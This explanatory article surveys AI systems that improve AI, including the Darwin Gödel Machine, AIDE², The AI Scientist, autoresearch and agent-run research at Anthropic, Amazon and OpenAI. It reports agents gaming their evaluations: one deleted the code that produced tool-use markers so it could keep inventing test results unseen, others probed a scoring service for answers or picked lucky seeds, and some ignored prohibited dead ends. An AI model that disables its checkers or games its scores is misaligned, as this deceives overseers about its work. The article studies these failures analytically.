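Researchers have built small systems in which AI improves AI. The idea goes back to *Gödel Machines* (2003), in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help.

A Gödel machine starts with a routine for its ordinary task, a routine that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, what its designers know about its environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future success and takes into account the computing resources used. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and candidate proofs. The machine switches to new code once it has a proof that switching now yields more utility than keeping the old code. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the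 proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its old code, it can still search further and find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that it isn't worth waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the changes globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and resources. However, the machine must ignore any rewrite it can't prove is better. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power could miss some improvements. A machine with realistic computing power would also miss those whose proofs take too long to find.

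Requiring proof that a change will help rules out nearly every change to agents built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how the model was trained and on the task, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. But anyone can run the changed agent on some tasks and count the successes, so later systems replaced proof with testing. Testing can't provide certainty, because it covers only some tasks, scores vary by luck, and a high score may come from exploiting the test.

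Testing also requires a model good enough to propose useful changes. In STOP, a system published by Zelikman and colleagues, a short program that improves other programs receives its own code as input. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, recounts that average performance rose from round to round when GPT-4 proposed the changes and fell when weaker models proposed them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

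Zhang and colleagues began with a single coding agent, which consisted of a fixed model in a simple harness with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a program picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent tries 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. It joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The program favours parents that score well and have few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

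The archive makes the system Darwinian and helps it recover from bad changes, which would be harder if it always built on its latest version. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, but their line later outscored every earlier agent.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned, for example, to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. The gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the run, the starting agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the best discovered agent scored 59.5%.

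The size of the Polyglot gain also depends on which tasks are scored. The score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 tasks used to choose among agents, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, almost a third less.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coding agent is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. When they had the starting agent make all the modifications instead, the gains soon tapered off, which supports this assumption. But *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that the best current agent doesn't necessarily produce the strongest descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by a measure taken over whole lineages.

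The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change its own archive or its rules for choosing parents. Hyperagents, another successor, makes the procedure that generates new agents editable. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that some of the surrounding rules for evaluating and accepting changes may still be fixed.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call, complete with invented test results, instead of using the tool. The harness put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checker searched the model's own text for imitations of those markers. One agent cheated by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although it had been told to leave them alone, and reached a perfect score after only two modifications. The model then had no markers to imitate, so it could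 go on inventing results without the checker detecting them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

### AIDE²: two loops and a hidden grade

The start-up Weco applied the same approach to AI research tasks in a system called AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two loops, one inside the other.

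In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It changes the code, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers both the agent's own output and running the code. It then submits one version of its choice. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and the design of harnesses for other agents.

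The agent sees a public score while it works on each task. A program then computes a private score from data the agent never sees, and the agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The rewritten agent attempts all the tasks on the same budget, and a program keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. The rewriter ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agents on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, because grading a rewrite costs much more than proposing it.

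With a fixed budget, an agent can't raise its grade by spending more, so a higher grade reflects more progress per dollar. The private score guards against agents that do well only on the data they can see. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the program rejected had beaten the best agent so far on the public score. The protection is incomplete because the rewriter sees the private grades and, over many proposals, could gradually tailor the research agents to these particular tasks.

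### What eight days of rewriting produced

In an eight-day run, the rewriter made 99 proposals and the program kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The program kept two proposals in one repeat run and four in the other.

Luck alone could account for about that many acceptances. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens if none of the proposals is any better than the starting agent and the scores differ only by chance. The first proposal has a one in two chance of beating the starting agent, the second has a one in three chance of being the best so far, and so on. For 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

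1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If the repeat runs were as long as the main one, luck alone would produce about 12.6 acceptances across the three runs, and the actual total was 13. This comparison is rough because some proposals crashed and received no grade, and the errors in the grades may not be independent. Still, the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that the agents improved.

The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites. If the accepted rewrites had scored well only by luck, their average gain on new tasks would be about zero. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the best agents as of steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent. Higher scores are better, and each figure is given with one standard error.

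| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest optimisation problems) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (a weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

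Both discovered agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the improvement is real. It is less clear whether they beat the agent that humans engineered over two years. The agent from step 85 ties with the human-built agent on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of the error. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-built agent does no better there than the starting agent, so it is a weak baseline. WeatherBench 2 is a single task with three runs per agent. The discovered agents found a good solution in every run, while the starting and human-built agents each found a comparable one at most once.

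Much of the gain probably comes from shorter prompts, which allow more attempts on a fixed budget. The starting agent, a deliberately simplified version of an older one, put its entire history into every prompt. The agent from step 85 uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. It also rotates among five styles of solution, from conservative to aggressive. Every five steps, it tries a different style on its best solution so far, so that it doesn't keep refining one that has stopped improving.

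Other parts of its code seem to do nothing. One rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it. They say it's unclear which components drive the performance.

The agent from step 85 also contains a patch for one task's scoring script, which had crashed whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues regard the patch as a repair, which seems right. But an agent that can change its evaluator can also disable it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

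Reward hacking also fell, although the grade didn't measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, then used those programs to train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program looked faster on its own but, in real use, crashed or lost more than half of the speed-up. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the step-85 agent had about three fewer instances of reward hacking than the human-built agent and about nine fewer than the starting agent. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the drop from the starting agent.

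### How recursive the run was

Srikanth and colleagues use "recursive" to mean only that each accepted rewrite becomes the agent edited in the next round, not that the system gets better at improving itself. By that definition, engineers who keep editing the latest version of a compiler are also working recursively. In the main run, the human-built agent wrote all 99 proposals. It edited the discovered agents, but none of them did any rewriting.

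*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reserves the term "self-improvement" for systems in which one agent both does the tasks and edits its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this definition, but the definition excludes systems that use separate agents for the two jobs, such as AIDE². In another respect, AIDE² comes closer to the loop in Good's argument, because it produces a research agent that could take over the rewriting.

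The models' weights never changed either. All of the gains came from the harness, which limits how far such a run can go without a better model. Some gains may also shrink as models improve. On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash with the harness from step 85 scored slightly higher than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting harness, at the same cost per run. On MLE-Bench, however, the step 85 harness made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5. *Dalek* also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which automatic harness improvement did not consistently beat letting the model do more work on each problem with the same budget. Other research changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), for example, a model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself.

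Srikanth and colleagues tried a discovered agent as the rewriter in what they call the ignition test. They made three runs of 50 steps with the discovered agent, taken from step 47, and three with the human-built agent. All six began by rewriting the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs with the discovered agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but they consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

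More runs of the same kind might not settle the question. The main run ended at nearly the same grade, 0.778, so even a better rewriter may be unable to raise the grade much above 0.78 on these tasks. The test also compares a discovered agent with a human-built one. To find out whether the loop itself had produced a better rewriter, researchers would have to compare the agent from step 47 with the simple agent the loop started from.

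### What a decisive trial would need

Growing gains during a run don't by themselves show that the rewriter is getting better, because the agent it works on changes too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any rewriter can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early rewriter works on A and a later one on B, the later one seems better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Conversely, a rewriter that has improved may achieve smaller gains because the system it works on has little room left to improve.

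They therefore call for a swap test, in which an earlier and a later rewriter start from the same system with the same budget. Researchers then compare the resulting systems on tasks that neither rewriter used. If the later rewriter produces better systems, the improvement procedure has improved. To show that the gains compound, researchers need a series of these tests in which the later rewriter's advantage keeps growing.

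The Darwin Gödel Machine compared a modifier that could change with a fixed one. Letting the modifier change helped over a whole run, but the two versions soon had different agents to work on, so the comparison does not isolate the modifier's effect. In Hyperagents, the researchers moved the improved modifier to new tasks along with the agent it had been improving, so the modifier's share of the gain remains unknown.

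Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and found 90 that apply it to their own system. Of these, 26 claim a better improvement procedure, but only four tested the claim by swapping the original and later procedures under matched budgets. The later procedure did better in three of these tests, and the fourth, of STOP, had mixed results. In MetaRSI, one of the three, the updated procedure added 7.2 points to a system and the original added 4.9. These results are some evidence that an improvement procedure can improve, but none shows the gain growing over many rounds.

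In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a model revises the written method that guides its own improvement runs. Within this loop, each new method gets two short runs that start from the same original harness, so no method can benefit from the work of an earlier one. A final comparison would still need fresh tasks, because the model reads the results of these runs.

For AIDE², the main obstacle is the time and computing a trial would take. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the discovered agent is truly better by 0.01, the usual rule of thumb gives about 16 runs per rewriter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference were half as large, the trial would need about 64 runs per rewriter. At the pace of the main run, 50 steps take about four days, and each final agent would then need testing on the held-out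 benchmarks.

### Why every loop depends on its evaluator

An improvement loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, so the evaluator's mistakes also accumulate over many rounds. The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks evaluators by how far a passing result can be trusted.

| Evaluator | What a pass means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The statement follows from the axioms | It may be the wrong statement, and few goals can be put in this form |
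| Tests and benchmarks | The change worked on the cases tried | Other cases fail, or the system learns to exploit the test |
| Trained reward model or AI judge | The result resembles what the judge prefers | The judge may favour long answers or ones like its own |
| The model's opinion of its own work | The model is confident | It may be confidently wrong |

The Gödel machine is at the top of this ranking. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rank lower because they rely on tests, which guarantee less but work for far more tasks. Methods further down apply to even more tasks. An AI judge can score an essay or a research idea, for which no test exists, and a model can give an opinion on anything.

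AI models that revise their own work without outside information tend to repeat themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a study called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers this way for ten rounds. The amount of change from one version to the next fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to increase the amount of change again.

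### How loops fail

Reward hacking doesn't require intent to cheat. Earlier work on reward models found that if a system optimises hard enough for a learned score, true quality first rises with the score and then falls. When a model's confidence serves as its reward, training most strongly reinforces its most confident mistakes.

A separate evaluation at the end catches this only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the hidden rate of correct answers stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so checking with another company's model would not have exposed the problem. In a robotics study they cite, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

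Telling the system not to cheat offers little protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers despite its instructions. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an explanatory article on several of these systems, concludes that hidden tests and private scores work better than anti-cheating prompts. Letting a system edit its own evaluator is also risky. Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 14 allow this, and 8 of those report no fixed outside standard to govern the changes.

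Loops that train a model on its own output also have a problem called model collapse, in which rare material keeps dropping out over many generations and little brings it back. Suppose 1% of a model's texts contain some rare but correct expression, and the next model learns from 100 of those texts. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.99^100, or 37%, in which case the next model has no examples to learn it from. Shumailov and colleagues found this effect in models trained repeatedly on their own output. AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid it because they never retrain the model.

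The usual remedy for degradation is to keep adding outside data or to filter the output with a reliable check. Chen and colleagues find that a completely closed loop degrades, as theory predicts, but no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent it.

Loops can also lose variety in the problems they work on. In self-play training, one copy of a model generates problems and another solves them. The first copy tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, and the second stops learning anything new. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protects against a similar narrowing by keeping weaker agents with unusual designs available as parents.

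Chen and colleagues describe another failure, in which the loop may keep optimising for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, even when the evaluator is reliable and the loop stays varied. In experiments where agents tried to rediscover the laws behind simulated physics, some reached the correct answer and would have passed an evaluator that checked only the answer, even though they defended an explanation that their own data contradicted.

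## Demonstrations of AI running whole AI research projects

Each research agent that AIDE² produced started with working code and a score to improve. A whole research project also includes choosing a question and deciding whether to believe the answer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which evaluates agents on 100 research tasks, divides the work into six stages: forming an idea, finding and summarising earlier work, running experiments, analysing the results, writing them up, and reviewing the finished product.

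A mistake at one stage spoils the later ones. An experiment is pointless if someone has already published the idea, and careful analysis of its output won't help if the experiment has a bug. The evaluation found 45 patterns of failure, six of them in the last stage, where agents check their own work. Some agents went through a checklist without looking closely, and some raised their review score without improving the research. An AI judge that could open the agents' files caught many more failures than one that couldn't, so reading an agent's own account is a poor way to check its work.

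### The AI Scientist

The best-known system that attempts every stage of a research project is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university collaborators. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its process, which starts with a person naming a field within machine learning. A model then proposes research directions, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to published work.

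To test an idea, the system writes a basic prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and removes or varies components to find out which matter. It keeps a branching tree of program versions and labels a version faulty if it crashes or produces a misleading graph. The system then either tries to repair a faulty version or extends one that works. After each step, a model picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats some experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary.

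The system then fills in a conference template from its notes and graphs and looks up papers to cite. An AI reviewer writes five reviews of the manuscript, and a model acting as the conference chair combines them into a decision. The process takes anywhere from several hours to more than 15 hours.

The AI reviewer is about as accurate as human reviewers but makes different mistakes. On papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, it was right 66% of the time when accepted and rejected papers counted equally. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier conference's consistency test. But the AI reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Without human oversight, such a lenient reviewer would let through a lot of weak work. Lu and colleagues also rely on the AI reviewer for their finding that newer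 models write better papers.

They therefore tried human reviewers as well. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI, higher than 55% of the papers by people. The workshop was about ideas that had failed, and the paper reported a negative result for a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

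The workshop accepted one of The AI Scientist's three papers. It accepted 70% of submissions overall, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. The main conference accepted 32%. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The system's common faults include undeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the idea, and inaccurate citations.

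The researchers also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that ideas fitted the workshop, that the code ran and followed the plan, and that the formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers. They point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost, but someone would still have had to pick out those three, which takes research judgment. According to an editorial carried by The Point, peer review led the team to tone down its original claims about automating the entire research process, because people had helped with the filtering.

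### Weak teachers and strong students

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train models that know more than they do. Researchers imitate this situation by letting a small, weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. Many of the labels are wrong, and the problem is to get the strong model to perform as well as if they had all been right. The measure of success is

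performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a new method that gets the student to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each worked in an isolated workspace, and they shared findings and code through a forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

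One of their methods estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, using clues such as how confident the teacher is and whether the untrained student agrees. It then combines each teacher label with the student's guess, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable for that kind of example, and trains the student on the result. It recovered 0.78 of the gap.

The comparison favoured the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and the agents could start from the code the people had written. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. But agents cost about $22 an hour, so a lab can afford to give them seven times as many hours. In terms of the growth models, the study shows that AI can supply cheap research labour for a problem with an automatic score.

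The researchers chose the problem, the data and the scoring method, and they gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. When nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. But in preliminary tests, agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they could choose to run a quick check first.

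The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to the scoring service as often as they liked, so some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Some changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. On a set of coding problems, they ran the code to see if it worked, which bypassed both teacher and student. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the cheating only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

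Performance on new data is therefore better evidence than the 0.97. Clark (2026) quotes results in *Import AI 454* for the agents' best method, which recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. In these tests, the researchers could adjust each method's settings but not the method itself.

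Wen and colleagues then tried the method that weighs the teacher's labels against the student's guesses on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to extract the larger model's own guesses. This was a single attempt, using a different method from the one that had reached 0.97. The agents' discoveries may still work on production models, but there is no evidence so far that they do.

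### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a much simpler research loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). It needs one graphics processor and three files. The first file prepares the data and scores the results, and the agent must not change it. The second defines and trains a small language model, and the agent can change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person wrote in plain English.

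The agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower score means better prediction. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. A five-minute run can favour changes that only help early in training or only on small models, so it matters that the 20 changes, found on a model with 12 layers, also worked on one with 24. Karpathy's nanochat project keeps a record of how quickly eight H100 chips can train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The times below come from the project's *Leaderboard*.

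| Date in 2026 | Main change | Found by | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | First record | People | 3.04 hours |
| February 2 | Less precise but faster arithmetic | People | 2.91 hours |
| February 5 | More text per training step | People | 2.76 hours |
| March 3 | A different training dataset | People | 2.02 hours |
| March 9 | Autoresearch's changes | Agent | 1.80 hours |

The agent cut the time by 11%, more than people had gained from faster arithmetic or from larger steps. The biggest gain, 27%, came from switching datasets. The agent can't make that change in the published version of autoresearch, because the data are in the file it isn't allowed to edit. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor found a better one.

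Small-scale results don't always carry over to larger models. On the leaderboard, for example, the original amount of text per training step had been tuned on a 12-layer model and was too small for a 26-layer one. Five repeat runs confirmed that the agent's changes still worked at 24 layers, which was not guaranteed.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older techniques that automatically search for good model designs and settings. He replied that those techniques were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The list of changes in *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* partly supports each side. Several are better optimiser settings, which an ordinary search could have found. But the agent also noticed that a multiplier was missing from the attention mechanism, which lets the model weigh different parts of the text. An ordinary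 search could have found this only if someone had listed the multiplier as an option in advance.

Some of the changes that such loops keep are harmful. The company Prime Intellect ran later contests in which agents tried to speed up training. When it removed the components of one agent's solution one at a time, it found that some had been slowing training down, and dropping them improved the record.

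Autoresearch isn't recursive, because the model it improves is much smaller than the one running the agent and couldn't take over the agent's job. Karpathy still expects every leading lab to use the approach at scale, with groups of agents tuning small models and the best ideas being moved to larger ones. He acknowledges that this will be much harder than working on Autoresearch's 630 lines of code.

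### Twelve weeks of autoresearch at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes what a team working on Amazon's book recommendations learned when each experiment took hours instead of minutes. The twelve-week project included more than 220 experiments and some manual engineering.

They applied the method to two systems. The first represents each book as a list of numbers so that books bought by the same customers end up close together. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Each experiment on this system took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. The second system sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its experiments cost about 1/760 as much.

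On the expensive system, four weeks of manual work had produced a score of 3.79%. An agent that could change only the settings and architecture scored 3.73%, while one that could rewrite the whole program reached 4.17%, only 1.10 times the manual result, and then stalled. The team added a second agent to repair bugs before each run, which raised the score to 5.48%. They then added a third to suggest a different direction when progress stopped, and the score reached 6.90%, or 1.82 times the manual result.

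That last figure comes from the best of 11 test dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the manual result. The later set-ups also built on the earlier ones' discoveries, so Chandran and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of extra agents from that of extra time. On the cheaper system, the best result was 2.1 times the manual score, and people supplied the changes of direction between runs, including the one that led to that result.

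The experiments failed in similar ways on both systems. In one run, eleven experiments in a row timed out before a person stepped in. At least six times, an agent tested a training length that its instructions listed as a known failure, reasoning that circumstances had changed. Agents kept making tiny adjustments to exhausted ideas, and they treated a 15-hour experiment the same as a 30-minute one.

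A written list may keep agents from forgetting past failures. *Auto-RecSys* (2026), which also describes agents improving an industrial recommender system, reports on 31 experiments in which the agent read a list of 19 dead ends, each explicitly prohibited. The list prevented known errors. After a major change to the underlying model, the only further error was a bug that nobody had seen before.

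A bad score is harder to fix. The agent on the cheaper system found that it could raise its score by creating more clusters, which made the books in each one more alike. Eventually many of the smallest clusters contained a single book, and the hierarchy became useless for browsing. People added a limit and further measures, but no run met all three of the team's criteria at once. The agent never questioned whether the score was the right one. Chandran and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem that rules out running the system without people.

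In one counterexample, the agent on the expensive system noticed during an unrelated experiment that 83% of the books had no representation because the purchase data didn't cover them. It designed a substitute based on each book's text, which extended the system to every book in the catalogue. Nobody had asked for this, and it did not raise the score. The agent could spot the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

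Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of an engineer's time. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts failed and repeated experiments as work saved. The scores are based on past purchases, and trials with real customers were still under way.

### One model trains another

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained a smaller model called Luna. Post-training follows the long first phase of training and turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and performs particular tasks well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the "fairly under-specified prompt" in which a researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable graphics processors, start the training script and verify that everything was running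 correctly.

An OpenAI researcher said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. Two days later, another employee, Jason Liu, explained that most of the configuration already existed because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the training. Liu estimated that this saved two researchers perhaps two weeks, which he still called "a huge deal".

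This was more engineering than research, by Anthropic's distinction between the two. People had already decided what Luna should learn and how to teach it, and nobody asked Sol to find a better method. Luna went on sale, and OpenAI says it nearly matches the best performance of the earlier GPT-5.5 on knowledge work at less than half the estimated cost. But there is no version of Luna post-trained by people to compare it with, so its performance can't be used to measure Sol's contribution. Sol also trained a model weaker than itself, whereas Good's argument requires machines that build better ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places neither model at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. R&D World reports that METR concluded Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible.

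In a later case, an agent did more of the research. In *Autoresearch for Data*, Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, let an agent use 11,000 hours of H100 time to find the best mixture of data for training a model with 2 billion weights that handles both images and text. The data mixture is part of the training recipe, which Sol had received ready-made. The team scored the runs in two ways, and each method ranked a different run first. More computing time can't resolve that, because someone has to decide which score matters.

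In its plans for a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement, Sakana AI wants The AI Scientist to help build new models, which would then run The AI Scientist. The company says its earlier systems sometimes changed themselves in ways that passed benchmarks but failed in real use.

### Goals, scores and missing attempts

People set the overall goal in all of these demonstrations. The demonstrations differ in how the results were scored and how much of the failed work is public.

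| Demonstration | Who chose the goal | Who or what scored the result | Attempts not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People chose the theme, the system chose the question | Workshop reviewers | The main article gives no number of discarded drafts |
| Weak-to-strong study | Anthropic's researchers | An automatic test, open to unlimited submissions | Unknown, since there is no total count |
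| Autoresearch | Karpathy | An automatic test, then repeat runs on a larger model | About 680 of 700 experiments, known only as a total |
| Amazon | The recommendation team | Automatic tests that the agents could not edit | Most of the 220 or more, known mainly through totals and examples |
| Luna | OpenAI | Not stated in OpenAI's account of the demonstration | Unknown |

Unseen attempts matter because the best of many scores may be high partly by luck, as with the accepted rewrites in AIDE². If agents try 100 equally good methods and random error moves each score by about 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.05 too high on average. That could explain a small gain, but not a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The later tests on mathematics and coding problems, and Karpathy's on a larger model, guard against this error.

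The reliability of The AI Scientist depends partly on how many drafts people discarded. Lu and colleagues reported the outcome of all three papers they submitted, so the one success in three is not selectively reported, but it covers only papers that people had already screened. If they chose three from ten, the pipeline is fairly reliable, but if they chose three from a few hundred, someone has to sort through mostly unusable output. Similarly, a successful Luna run would mean much more if it came from the first prompt than if it followed a dozen failures.

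## Tests of whether agents can make new discoveries about AI

The developers who demonstrated whole research projects chose which results to publish. A benchmark's tasks and scoring are fixed before any agent starts, so failures count as well as successes. Older benchmarks for AI research also fix the goal, which makes them easy to score but leaves agents little to discover. Newer tests leave more choices to the agents, which do much worse on them.

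### Benchmarks that fix the goal

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. At the hardest level, the only guidance is the README file that came with the code. When Siegel and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, their best agent solved 21% of the tasks at this level. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues found that the best agent solved every task in a corrected version, and the next four tied at 97.4%.

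Strong agents exposed faults in the benchmark. Of the 45 original tasks, 15 had errors such as wrong reference answers, and 20 allowed shortcuts such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. After Nadgir and colleagues repaired or replaced these tasks, scores stayed close to the maximum, and the best agents did equally well on a second set of papers, mostly from engineering and physics. Agents can do this work, but they can't tell how well they have done it. In repeated runs, five agents solved 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The headline score doesn't measure whether agents know which results to trust, which is part of research judgment.

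MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. When OpenAI released it in 2024, the best agent won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. ML-Master 2.0, an agent from January 2026, won medals in 56.4%. PostTrainBench, from March 2026, gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to post-train a small language model for a particular test. The best agent at its launch averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of these models averaged 51.1%. The developers had far more computing power, but they were training for general use rather than for these tests.

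High scores on these benchmarks show that agents have the engineering skill that research needs. They can't show that an agent can do research, because people did part of the research when they wrote the tasks. CORE-Bench can only mark answers that somebody has already obtained. In MLE-Bench, the organisers of each competition chose the question, the data and the scoring method. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that raising a known score step by step doesn't teach an agent which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to start again.

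### Tuning a method or inventing one

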